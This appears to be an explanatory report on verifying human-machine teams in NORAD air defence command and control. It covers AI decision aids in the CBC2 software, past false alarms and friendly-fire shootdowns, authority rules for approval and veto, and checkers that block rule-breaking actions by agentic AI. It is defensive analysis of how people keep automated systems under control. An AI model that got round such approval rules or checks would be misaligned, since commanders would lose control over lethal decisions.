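# Human-autonomy teaming and its verification in air defence command and control

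## What air defence command and control does, and what it means to verify a human-machine team

Air defence means detecting aircraft and missiles that approach a territory, identifying them, and stopping those that threaten it. Command and control (C2) links the radars to the fighters through the people, procedures and systems that a commander uses to learn what is happening and direct forces. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which Canada and the United States founded in 1958 and staff together, does this for North America. Since 2023, its operators have been receiving Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), new software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to help them follow air traffic and choose a response. An operator and such software form a human-autonomy team, which is one or more people and one or more partly independent machines that depend on each other to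 do a shared task. Verifying the team means showing that it meets its stated requirements, which is harder than showing that the software does.

### NORAD's missions and structure

The Government of Canada's *NORAD Authorities and Operations*, a set of ministerial briefing notes from spring 2023, defines NORAD's three missions. Aerospace warning means detecting, validating and warning of an attack on North America by aircraft, missiles or space vehicles. Aerospace control means detecting, intercepting and if necessary engaging any "air-breathing" threat, meaning one whose engine needs air. The term covers aircraft and cruise missiles but not ballistic missiles. Maritime warning, which the two governments added in 2006, means assessing intelligence about the sea approaches and passing it on.

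Only aerospace control includes the use of force. NORAD would warn of a ballistic missile attack, but the interceptors belong to US Northern Command, a purely American command under the same general. *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (Guillot, 2026), his testimony to the US Senate as head of both commands, describes Army National Guard crews who operate the interceptors for Northern Command. Morrison, Charron and Fergusson (2026) point out in *Action-Reaction* that warning still matters greatly because it gives American leaders time to decide on nuclear retaliation. They find maritime warning the least integrated of NORAD's three missions, and note that the Canadian region's air operations centre has no resident liaison officer to speak for the navy. The AI in CBC2 is mostly relevant to aerospace control.

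NORAD's main headquarters is at Peterson in Colorado. The Government of Canada's *North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD)* lists the headquarters of the three regions below it as Elmendorf for Alaska, Winnipeg for Canada, and Tyndall in Florida for the continental United States. Each region exercises operational command and control, deciding how to use forces across a very large area. The sectors below the regions work at the tactical level, dealing with particular aircraft over the next few minutes. Canada's sector is at North Bay, Ontario. The continental US region has two sectors, which the Western Air Defense Sector's *WADS Related Fact Sheets* place at McChord in Washington State and at Rome, New York.

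Most of the incidents a sector handles are not attacks. Guillot told the senators that in 2025 NORAD fighters scrambled from the ground 77 times and diverted from airborne patrols another 136 times to identify unauthorised aircraft and escort them away from Washington and from temporarily restricted airspace. They also intercepted long-range Russian aircraft 16 times.

### One aircraft, from first echo to review

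In an invented example, an aircraft is 300 km off Canada's Atlantic coast, inside the Canadian Air Defence Identification Zone, where aircraft must identify themselves. It is flying straight towards land at 900 km/h and does not answer the radio. According to Government of Canada briefing notes, NORAD tracks such an object, identifies it, investigates whether it is a threat, and escorts it out of the zone if necessary. The division of labour described below simplifies how an air defence crew typically works.

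Air defence command and control begins with a radar echo. Software discards most echoes, such as those from birds, weather and the ground, before anyone sees them. A surveillance operator then judges whether each new symbol on the screen is plausibly an aircraft. The operator's picture therefore already depends on someone's decision about what the filter should remove. A filter that removes slow-moving objects, for example, easily passes a jet at 900 km/h but can hide a balloon. Morrison and colleagues report that NORAD struggled at first to see the Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed North America in early 2023 because its older radars deliberately filtered out slow-moving objects.

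As more echoes arrive, perhaps from several radars, software combines them into a track, its running estimate of one object's position and movement. The operator checks that two symbols are not the same aircraft and that the track has not jumped to a neighbouring aircraft. The track shows that the aircraft is covering 15 km a minute and will cross the coast in 20 minutes, so every later step has to be finished within that time.

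The next step is identification, which means deciding what the tracked object is and whether it may be hostile. An identification operator compares the track with filed flight plans, checks for a reply from its transponder (a device that answers radar with a code), and asks civilian air traffic control what it knows. Controllers radio the aircraft and get no answer. It may have a broken radio or a crew on the wrong frequency, or it may be a hijacked aircraft or a foreign bomber, and the operator cannot yet tell which. The accurate label is therefore "unknown", which means that the air defence crew has not identified the aircraft and does not imply anything about the pilot's intentions.

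The crew commander then decides whether to seek a closer look, and the sector and region arrange for fighters. Sending fighters to look is fairly ordinary, but the authority to fire can lie far above the sector. In February 2023 a US aircraft under NORAD command shot down an unidentified object at 39,000 feet over central Yukon. According to the Canadian notes, the Prime Minister gave the order with the US President's agreement. NORAD fighters also investigated similar objects over Alaska and Lake Huron that month, but those were shot down under the authority of US Northern Command. Anyone who tests a decision aid has to know which of these decisions it is meant to support.

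If fighters launch, a controller on the ground guides them to the track, and the pilot flies alongside to look at the aircraft, which no radar operator can do. The pilot's report may overturn everything the crew had believed. If the silent aircraft is an airliner with a dead radio, the fighters only escort it.

Afterwards, people reconstruct what happened and ask what to change. This review has no deadline, and it is where a crew finds out whether its identification was right. After the balloon, NORAD adjusted its standard operating procedures to better see small or slow objects.

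### What CBC2 adds

Before 2023, the sectors used the Battle Control System-Fixed, which runs on hardware at each site. Its intended successor, CBC2, is a collection of small cloud-hosted programs from several companies, with the contractor SAIC as integrator. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force primed to deliver initial cloud-based C2 capability to Northcom, NORAD*, an SAIC executive said that five sectors used to have their own radars and their own views, and now share one picture. The count of five apparently includes Hawaii, which lies outside NORAD's three regions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that operators no longer see information from different sensors on different screens.

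The number of data sources depends on what is counted. The War Zone's *North American Airspace Defense Getting Cloud-Based Backbone Next Month*, from September 2023, quotes an Air Force release that gives a figure of more than 750 radar feeds. Morrison and colleagues write that NORAD as a whole draws on more than a thousand sensors. They base their case for AI on this volume of data, which they think even a well-trained team can no longer process in time.

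Official sources say that AI in CBC2 helps with "situational awareness", meaning an accurate grasp of what is in the sky, and produces courses of action. A course of action is a proposed sequence of steps to meet a commander's aim, such as which fighters to send from where. Both claims appear in the U.S. Air Force's *Secretary Kendall attends EADS CBC2 success, modernization milestone*, on the first rollout at the eastern sector. NORAD's account of a January 2024 demonstration at North Bay uses nearly the same wording, as does Burke (2024), *WADS rolls out new cloud-based command and control system*, about the western sector. Because the wording is so similar, the three releases should be treated as one source for these claims. The shared sentence does not identify the models, their training data or how often they err.

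It is also unclear whether the operator or the software proposes the courses of action. NORAD says the platform develops them. According to the release that The War Zone quotes, operators "create machine-generated courses of action" and send the resulting instructions directly from machine to machine. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, uses the more modest phrase "automated decision aids" in *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*. These descriptions could fit software that composes a plan or software that fills in a template after the operator has chosen the plan, and the two would need different tests. None of these accounts says the AI labels tracks as hostile.

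CBC2's most concrete AI predecessor is a prototype named Pathfinder, which CBC2 would build on, according to a report by US government auditors cited by The War Zone. Pathfinder sifted radar data that older systems discarded, and in one demonstration it tracked very small drones with unmodified civilian radars. This approach could plausibly fix the filtering that hid the balloon, but a demonstration on small drones does not show how the fielded product performs.

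CBC2 is probably in the sectors but still in development, with the older system as backup. The eastern sector began using it in October 2023. DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024) quotes the general in charge as saying that the Air Force had delivered it to every NORAD air defence sector by September 2024. He was already planning to extend it from the tactical to the operational level. In that same fiscal year, however, the Air Force's test centre postponed an operational assessment because the software was immature. The budget request of June 2025, summarised in HigherGov's *Region/Sector Operation Control Center Modernization Program*, still had CBC2 "eventually" taking over as the sectors' system of record and sought money to keep the older system going. The Air & Space Forces Association's panel transcript *DAF Battle Network*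 (2026) shows that the programme's new head named CBC2 among his core programmes in February 2026, but he did not announce that the sectors had switched the old system off. Nor did Guillot, whose testimony a month later does not mention CBC2.

### Automation, autonomy and the word "teammate"

Automation means that a machine carries out a function by itself, usually under rules fixed in advance. Autonomy is how much freedom an agent has, whether the agent is a person or a machine. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) divides it into two questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A soldier who may act only on an order has little autonomy for that action. A spacecraft that shuts itself down when it senses a fault has a lot of autonomy for that one purpose, even if it uses no AI.

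The two questions are more useful than a single scale, as the example of the silent aircraft shows. Software that computes the aircraft's time to the coast is only automation. A filter that discards an echo before any operator sees it has high autonomy over a narrow matter. A planner that recommends two fighters but cannot launch them is free to propose but not to act. The filter may be more dangerous than the planner because nobody can disagree with it.

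Experts disagree about whether any of this makes the machine a teammate. The National Academies committee bases the distinction on interdependence. A team member needs both a role on which others depend and some independence in carrying it out. A soldier relies heavily on a map, but the map is a tool because it has no role of its own in a common task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose objection the committee reports, would not call machines teammates at all. He doubts that designers can deliver what the word suggests and worries that users will be misled. He prefers terms like "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control.

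The committee concedes that current AI falls well short of a good teammate. It keeps the word as a standard to build towards, and because more capable machines need more coordination with the people around them. It adds that the military has long worked with animals, and that calling something a team member does not give it equal authority. Both sides want the human in charge, so they disagree partly about vocabulary. But a test could check Shneiderman's worry. An operator who thinks of CBC2 as a colleague may assume that it would have alerted them if the silent aircraft were odd, when it has no such function. Nothing in the official descriptions shows CBC2 adapting to its operator or noticing the operator's mistakes, so on present evidence "teammate" overstates what it does. "Human-autonomy team" is still a useful name for the unit under test.

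The choice of word also has consequences in regulation. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA-led 2025 paper on electric air taxis by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, observes that US airworthiness rules implicitly assume the aircraft is a tool of its pilot. Once a machine takes over functions, one agent may have the authority to do something while another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible agent must then monitor the other, which is extra work that may be unplanned. This evidence comes from civil aviation, but the same reasoning applies to air defence. If software sorts the tracks and the crew commander answers for the result, the commander must also monitor the software.

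### What there is to verify

Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation shows that those requirements are the right ones for the real task. In the balloon case, according to Morrison and colleagues, the radars removed slow objects because people had set them to. The radars would therefore have passed a test against that setting, even though the setting was wrong once surveillance balloons were a possibility. For the silent aircraft, a requirement might be to alert the operator within ten seconds when a track matches no flight plan. An engineer can verify that with recorded data. Validation would examine whether such an alert helps a crew that receives dozens a day because pilots forgot to file flight plans.

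Verifying a human-autonomy team means checking three things separately. The first is whether the machine formed a single correct track and gave sound advice about it. The second is whether the operator showed calibrated reliance, accepting the machine's advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. The third is whether the crew and software together identified the aircraft correctly and in time to act.

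A good machine does not guarantee good team performance. Suppose each track needs a yes-or-no judgement on whether to send fighters. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the machine advises correctly, *a* the share of correct advice that the crew accepts, and *r* the share of wrong advice that it rejects. The team is then right in a share *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r* of cases. In an invented example, the machine is right 90% of the time, and the crew accepts 98% of its good advice and rejects 80% of its bad advice. The team gets 96.2% of tracks right. An update then raises the machine's accuracy to 95%, which impresses the crew, so they check less and reject only 20% of the bad advice. The team now gets 94.1% right, which is worse than before the update and worse than the 95% the machine would achieve alone. If the crew still accepts 98% of the good advice, it must reject at least 38% of the bad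 advice for the team to match the updated machine.

The formula is crude because it counts a needless scramble and a missed bomber as equal errors, and assumes that one number describes a crew both on a quiet night and in a crisis. But it shows that testing *p* alone, however thoroughly, cannot establish how well the team performs. The National Academies committee reached a similar view by judgement rather than measurement. It expects a human-AI team to outperform either member alone only if the people can understand and predict the machine, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions based on its output, and control it in time.

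Using the machine well does not guarantee a good joint result either. Suppose the software wrongly labels the silent aircraft a scheduled airliner, and the operator spends eight minutes proving it wrong. The operator was right to doubt the label, but the aircraft is now 120 km closer. The joint result can also be good when both of the parts under test fail, as when software and operator both mistake an airliner for a bomber, but a fighter pilot looks out of the window and sees an airliner. This is why the committee holds that team performance does not break down into individual performances.

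People also contribute things that no requirement lists. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major aviation incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those malfunction cases there was no checklist or defined procedure. The sample includes only successful rescues, so it cannot show how often crews fail in the same position, but it does show that a test limited to written procedures would miss part of what the human is there for. Civil aviation has no settled method for testing that part. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, regulators asked the industry's standards committees to take better account of how crews actually respond to failures. Neogi and colleagues report that manufacturers still study this through their own processes, and that there is no agreed document on how to validate the human-machine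 interaction or how much evidence is enough.

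## Past failures of air defence systems and what they showed about testing

Official inquiries into past failures are some of the best public evidence of how air defence crews and their machines fail together. Four especially useful cases are NORAD's false missile warnings of November 1979 and June 1980, the American cruiser Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the Patriot batteries' shooting down of two friendly aircraft in 2003. In all four, people had minutes or less to decide whether to believe a machine's output, and each case yields a requirement that a tester could check today. However, the inquiries do not attribute any of these failures to machine learning, and the two NORAD cases concern missile warning, whereas CBC2 mostly serves aerospace control.

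### November 1979: test data on a live display

On 9 November 1979, screens in NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass missile attack on North America. The computers automatically sent the same warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's written explanation to President Carter that a test attack scenario had accidentally entered the live warning display. The duty staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, so they followed their mass-raid procedures by alerting forces and starting to verify it.

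Verification was quick because officers could compare the display with the sensors that were supposedly feeding it. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars and the early-warning satellites, which sense the heat of a launch, were working normally and had detected none. Officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and at the Pentagon's command centre noticed anomalies within a minute. Brown wrote that an emergency conference judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes and says the test data ran for only three. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, took off in response.

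In NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, software was simulating an attack to test a new computer system, called 427M, and the simulated data passed into the regular warning display. Nobody established how. In March 1980, after four months of investigation, NORAD's commander wrote to the head of the Air Force that tests had failed to replicate the precise failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had erred (Hartinger, 1980). The usual account, repeated in PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, is that a realistic training tape was loaded into the warning computer by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which accompanies declassified records, calls that account a distortion.

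The tape story is therefore more definite than the evidence allows. It also blames one careless person, when the more basic problem was that a test could reach the live system. NORAD officials had already seen this problem. The Archive's records show that they had asked for a separate computer for testing and were refused for lack of funds.

Brown told Carter that a new rule had made a repeat impossible by barring anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Within four months, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March a computer at a radar site not yet in service took a simulated target for a real one. On 6 March a wrongly set switch at a satellite ground station in Australia sent out test data as real. Neither event led to a military reaction.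 For the second test, all participants had received 72 hours' notice, warning lights at NORAD showed that a test was under way, and the users shared an open telephone line. Test data had still entered the live system, but the measures that helped people recognise it worked.

NORAD then got its separate computers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a $16 million offsite facility that duplicated the live system's functions so that engineers could test software away from it. A dedicated unit also began supervising tests in 1980. Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* credits the unit with about 150 test and exercise set-ups a year and no incident since its founding. This is the Air Force's account of its own unit. The article also states that command centres notified the president in 1979, but according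 to Brown's memorandum, officers saw no need for the higher-level conference that would have included him.

This case shows that simulated data must never appear on a live display without a mark identifying it as simulated. Each message has to carry the mark, because a rule about cables would not have caught the mistaken radar target of 5 March. Testers can try to violate this requirement on an offsite copy of the system by using wrong switch settings, misrouting files and placing simulated targets close to real ones. The test fails if even one unmarked simulated message reaches the live side.

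### June 1980: a faulty chip and unchecked messages

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In June 1980 a device that prepared them for transmission began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the fault to a single chip.

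NORAD's own screens received their data by another route. They never showed the false missiles, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to others, so its staff saw no sign on their screens that their own equipment was reporting an attack.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, because aircraft on the ground would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. The display cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and later 220 more that had supposedly landed.

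Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. But the procedures continued after the officers had reached this conclusion. Convening a threat conference had set in motion the launch of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

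The first repair did not work. Engineers added a program to catch the error if it recurred, and on 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the source. The fault reappeared, the new program did not immediately identify it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD was still looking for the fault on the live system because the offsite facility did not open until late September. According to the National Security Archive, Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. A contractor still concluded from its analysis that the chip was the cause, so the diagnosis is probably right, but it rests partly on ruling out other causes.

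The later fixes dealt with the messages as well as the chip. NORAD added software that traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input. It also added a cyclic redundancy check. The sender calculates a short code from a message's contents, and the receiver recalculates it to detect any change in transmission. This check cannot catch an error introduced before the sender calculates the code, so the tracing mattered too. A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending, and the messages used to check the lines no longer looked like attack warnings. SAC's duty officer had previously been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After the changes, the officer in most conditions first compared NORAD's data with data direct from the sensors.

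Brown drew confidence from these "human safeguards". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose objections the National Security Archive summarises, thinks this too optimistic. If the false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis in relations, officers might have gone further. Hart and Goldwater question whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that arrived behind stray data, given the confusion they showed even after recognising the error. Brown himself feared that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. NORAD and the other posts held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980.

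This case supports a requirement that a command post be able to check a warning, in the time available before acting on it, against sensor data that did not pass through the equipment that produced the warning. Testers can corrupt messages on an offsite copy of the system and time how long crews take to notice. Some trials must contain a real attack, and some a real attack preceded by false data, because otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by dismissing every warning.

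### A system accepted with known deficiencies

The 427M system had serious problems before either false warning. GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981) states that its auditors had warned the Air Force about them, that no effective action followed, and that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the November alarm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had required commands to use standard computers, which NORAD had concluded would be inadequate. The auditors had reported in 1978 that a shortage of computing capacity forced NORAD to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements indefinitely. A system can pass verification more easily if managers postpone the requirements it would fail, so an acceptance report should list the postponed requirements and explain how crews are to manage without them.

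GAO attributed the false warnings to procedural errors and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages, not to these deficiencies, and found no link to the way the government bought the computers. The clearest connection between money and the failures is the refused request for a test computer. By the time GAO published *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), NORAD had addressed the known causes and provided backup systems, but false events had not stopped. NORAD's computers and those of other commands still did not process data identically.

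### USS Vincennes, 1988: correct data and a wrong belief

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracks many targets at once by radar and displays them to the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. Much of what follows comes from the endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at the front of Fogarty (1988), *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*. Crowe was not a neutral reader, since he held Iran principally responsible and Fogarty's findings contradicted his first public account of the aircraft's speed, altitude and route, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows.

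According to Crowe, Aegis performed as designed and its sensor data were accurate. The airliner was climbing, and the altitudes the captain received were correct until it was about 15 nautical miles away. But Crowe recommended examining ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screen, which suggests that the crew had to work out the trend from successive altitude readings.

A second piece of equipment may have misled them. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft's transponder, which replies with a code. The operator had aimed the signal at the area around Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield from which the airliner had just taken off, and the equipment did not automatically move that area with the aircraft. His console showed a military code that the airliner was not transmitting and that may have come from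 another aircraft. The ship's crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used that code.

The crew therefore believed that an F-14 was approaching. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the label. The sailor who coordinated tactical information then reported that the aircraft was descending. Three others supported this mistaken report, although Crowe notes that they may not have reached that view independently. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats throughout.

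Procedure would have allowed the captain to fire even without these errors. After an attack on another American warship, the Stark, commanders had received revised rules stressing that they need not wait to be shot at. The crew first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", which, unlike "unknown", includes a judgement about intent. Crowe thought the captain would have had to treat the aircraft the same way even if nobody had called it an F-14, and that the altitude error alone was probably not decisive. If he is right, a better display might not have saved the airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* gives the misreadings more weight, reporting that they prompted the captain to judge the aircraft a threat.

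The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the inquiry led to changes in the displays, which Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced. The display must make trends and doubtful evidence obvious to a busy crew. During a simulated gunboat fight, operators should be able to say within a few seconds whether a track is climbing and whether its IFF reply might belong to another aircraft. Testers should also record whether the commander's decision changes when the display improves. If it does not, the rules of engagement need more attention than the display.

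### Patriot, 2003: software built for a different battle

Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and, on 2 April 2003, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one of the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. Operators saw such classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon shows the category the computer chose, but not necessarily how close it came to choosing another.

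It is harder to establish what the crews believed, and the board warns that there is often too little data to identify exact causes. The board does say that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing according to which control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow all air traffic. The British summary of the Tornado loss, reported by The Register (2004), described inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly. These accounts are consistent with over-reliance, which laboratory studies examine more directly, but they do not show what either crew was thinking when it fired.

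Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, which the board thought suitable for heavy missile attacks, when people might not have time to consider each target. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Eight of the nine engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, so a test of missile defence alone would have given a good result. The board blamed a poor match between the system and the conditions, which was mainly a failure of validation in the terms used earlier. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

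Testing had already revealed part of the problem. The military version of IFF in use had performed very poorly in many training exercises, and did so again in Iraq. The board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix it properly. Batteries also had weak links to other air defence systems, and sometimes to their own battalion headquarters, so a crew might have been unable to consult anyone else.

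The number of friendly flights makes even a rare error serious. At a hypothetical error rate of one sortie in 10,000, software would mistake about four aircraft for missiles over 41,000 sorties, compared with nine real missiles. The requirement should therefore limit how often the machine and crew together fire on friendly aircraft, in traffic with a realistic proportion of friends to enemies. Some trials should include failed IFF and lost communications, because both occurred in Iraq. Trials must also include enemy missiles, so that crews cannot meet the limit by never firing.

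### Which requirements concern AI

Any complex system must mark simulated data and confirm warnings independently. A conventional chip and an accidental data transfer caused NORAD's false warnings. The display requirement is also general, but AI makes it harder to meet because a learned model's label may have no single piece of evidence behind it, whereas an operator can check the source of an IFF reply. If the display shows a confidence figure instead, testers must check that labels with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

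AI changes the Patriot requirement most. Engineers can read the rules in conventional software and look for aircraft that might satisfy the rule for a missile. They usually cannot do this for a learned classifier, and retraining it may remove some errors while introducing others. The measured rate of engagements of friendly aircraft would then apply only to the version and operating domain tested.

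AI can also weaken independent confirmation. Two models trained on the same recordings may make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between a radar and a satellite. In June 1980 officers noticed the error partly because different posts showed different numbers, and because sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. CBC2 gives the sectors one shared picture, which probably prevents many misunderstandings but could also spread a single wrong track to everyone. A useful test would put a false track into that picture while leaving the radar data correct, to check whether any operator can find the discrepancy in time.

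## How operator and machine share a decision, and where the exchange fails

An operator can catch a false track only if the decision is still open when the track appears and there is time to investigate it. Both conditions depend on how designers divide authority between the operator and the software. The software may only advise, leaving the operator to decide and act; it may prepare an action and carry it out once the operator approves; or it may act by itself unless the operator stops it. Some air defence weapons already act by themselves in this way. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, from a Pentagon information centre, describes an "automatic" mode in which the system launches countermeasures against a detected threat while operators supervise and can abort. The official accounts of CBC2 are consistent with software that advises or waits for approval,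 and none describes software that acts without an operator's instruction.

### Why "in the loop" is not a specification

Military officials usually describe these arrangements by placing a human "in" or "on" the loop, meaning the cycle from sensing to action. The terms are too loose to test because people define them differently. FedScoop's *AI needs humans 'on the loop' not 'in the loop'* defines a human in the loop as someone with complete control over starting or stopping an action, and a human on the loop as someone who oversees software that acts without prior approval. Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, mean much the same by "on the loop", but their human in the loop takes part in every phase of the decision, in parallel with the software. In Cowen and Williams (2021), *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a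 user on the loop controls only the planning of the automation. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs Air Force experiments with AI for battle managers, describes a computer that makes and ranks all the recommendations and a human "on the loop" who makes the final decisions, though by FedScoop's definition that person is in the loop.

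If the operator does nothing, the software acts under FedScoop's usage of "human on the loop" but not under Ohlund's. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would therefore drop the loop metaphor for most decision systems and state whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or only when instructed to. They point out that the loop was real in robotics, where sensor readings flow to a controller and instructions flow back to motors, but that most decision systems have no such return path. Their title, *Humanwashing*, is their term for using the loop metaphor to make a system look safe without disclosing what the human does.

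One label could not describe how people and machines share decisions across a whole air defence system. SIGNAL Media reports that Ohlund's team has mapped more than 50 command and control decision points to work out which belong to people and which to machines. Couch and Miller's proposed cockpit display divides even a single identification between pilot and machine. The pilot supervises the sensors, the merging of their data and the recommended identification, but makes the final identification personally.

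Software that only gives advice can also influence a decision. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) divide autonomy into five levels and place software that ranks options at only the second. They warn that even at this level, the ranking can narrow what a person considers before deliberation starts. If the software lists two fighter bases for the silent aircraft, the crew commander may not consider a third.

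### Writing authority as a rule

A checkable rule specifies who may do what, under which conditions, and what happens if nobody responds. The rules below are invented examples for the case of the silent aircraft.

| Authority | Rule | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The software may suggest an identification. Only the identification operator may enter one. | The log contains an identification that no operator entered. |
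| Approval | The software may send a scramble order only if the crew commander approved that order in the previous 60 seconds and the track's identification has not changed since. | An order left without a matching approval, or after the identification changed. |
| Veto | The software may report an unidentified track to the region 30 seconds after alerting the operator, unless the operator presses "hold". It may not do so while the operator's console is faulty. | A report left despite a hold, without the full 30 seconds' warning, or during a fault. |

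Testers can try to break each rule with simulated traffic by delaying approvals, disconnecting consoles and changing identifications at awkward moments. A commander could easily approve a launch 40 seconds before a controller reaches the pilot, who has been on the wrong frequency. Without the condition in the approval rule, the launch order would still go out.

Software can prevent breaches of such rules as well as log them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes languages in which testers specify rules, such as which classes of action need prior authorisation. A separate checker then blocks any action that would break a rule. The paper covers agentic AI, which pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own tools. No public evidence shows that CBC2 contains any, but the technique should also suit simpler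 software. It works for narrow rules like those in the table, but much less well for a broad goal such as "protect the coast", which is too vague for a checker to apply.

The choice between approval and veto determines which mistake the system risks when the operator does not respond. A system that needs approval waits, while one subject to veto acts. Let *p* be the probability that the software's recommendation is right, *M* the loss from failing to act when it is right, and *F* the loss from acting when it is wrong. The expected loss is *pM* from waiting and (1 − *p*)*F* from acting, so a veto is the better rule only if *pM* is larger. Suppose that *p* is 95%, a needless scramble loses 1 unit and a missed one loses 10. The expected loss is then 9.5 units from waiting and 0.05 from acting, which favours a veto. If the action is to fire, and destroying an airliner counts as a loss of 1,000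 units, the expected loss from acting rises to 50. If the loss from failing to act is still 10, waiting still has an expected loss of 9.5, so the system should require approval. These losses are invented, and *p* should be estimated from the moments when operators fail to respond, which are probably the busiest and may also be when the software is least accurate.

A crew could follow the approval rule perfectly while its commander approved everything unread, so requirements have to cover the conditions under which the commander decides as well as the software's permissions. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, lists six things a person needs to have control: freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding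 of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. The paper draws on a NATO research group that turned the six into draft requirements with blanks. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act, and each project has to fill in the bracketed blank and test it with users.

### The time budget

The time left for a human check is the warning time minus everything else that has to happen:

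*H* = *D*/*v* − (*d* + *c* + *r*)

*D* is the distance at which radar first detects the object, *v* is its speed, *d* is the time needed to form a track, *c* is the time spent passing information and orders, and *r* is the time the response takes. The silent aircraft, 300 km out and flying at 15 km a minute, covers that distance in 20 minutes. An object flying at 100 km a minute, about five times the speed of sound, covers it in 3. The other times in the table are assumptions.

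| | Silent aircraft, fighters respond | Fast object, fighters respond | Fast object, automatic links and a missile interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 20:00 | 3:00 | 3:00 |
| Forming a track | 1:00 | 1:00 | 0:20 |
| Communication | 2:00 | 2:00 | 0:10 |
| Response | 12:00 | 12:00 | 1:45 |
| Left for a human check | 5:00 | −12:00 | 0:45 |

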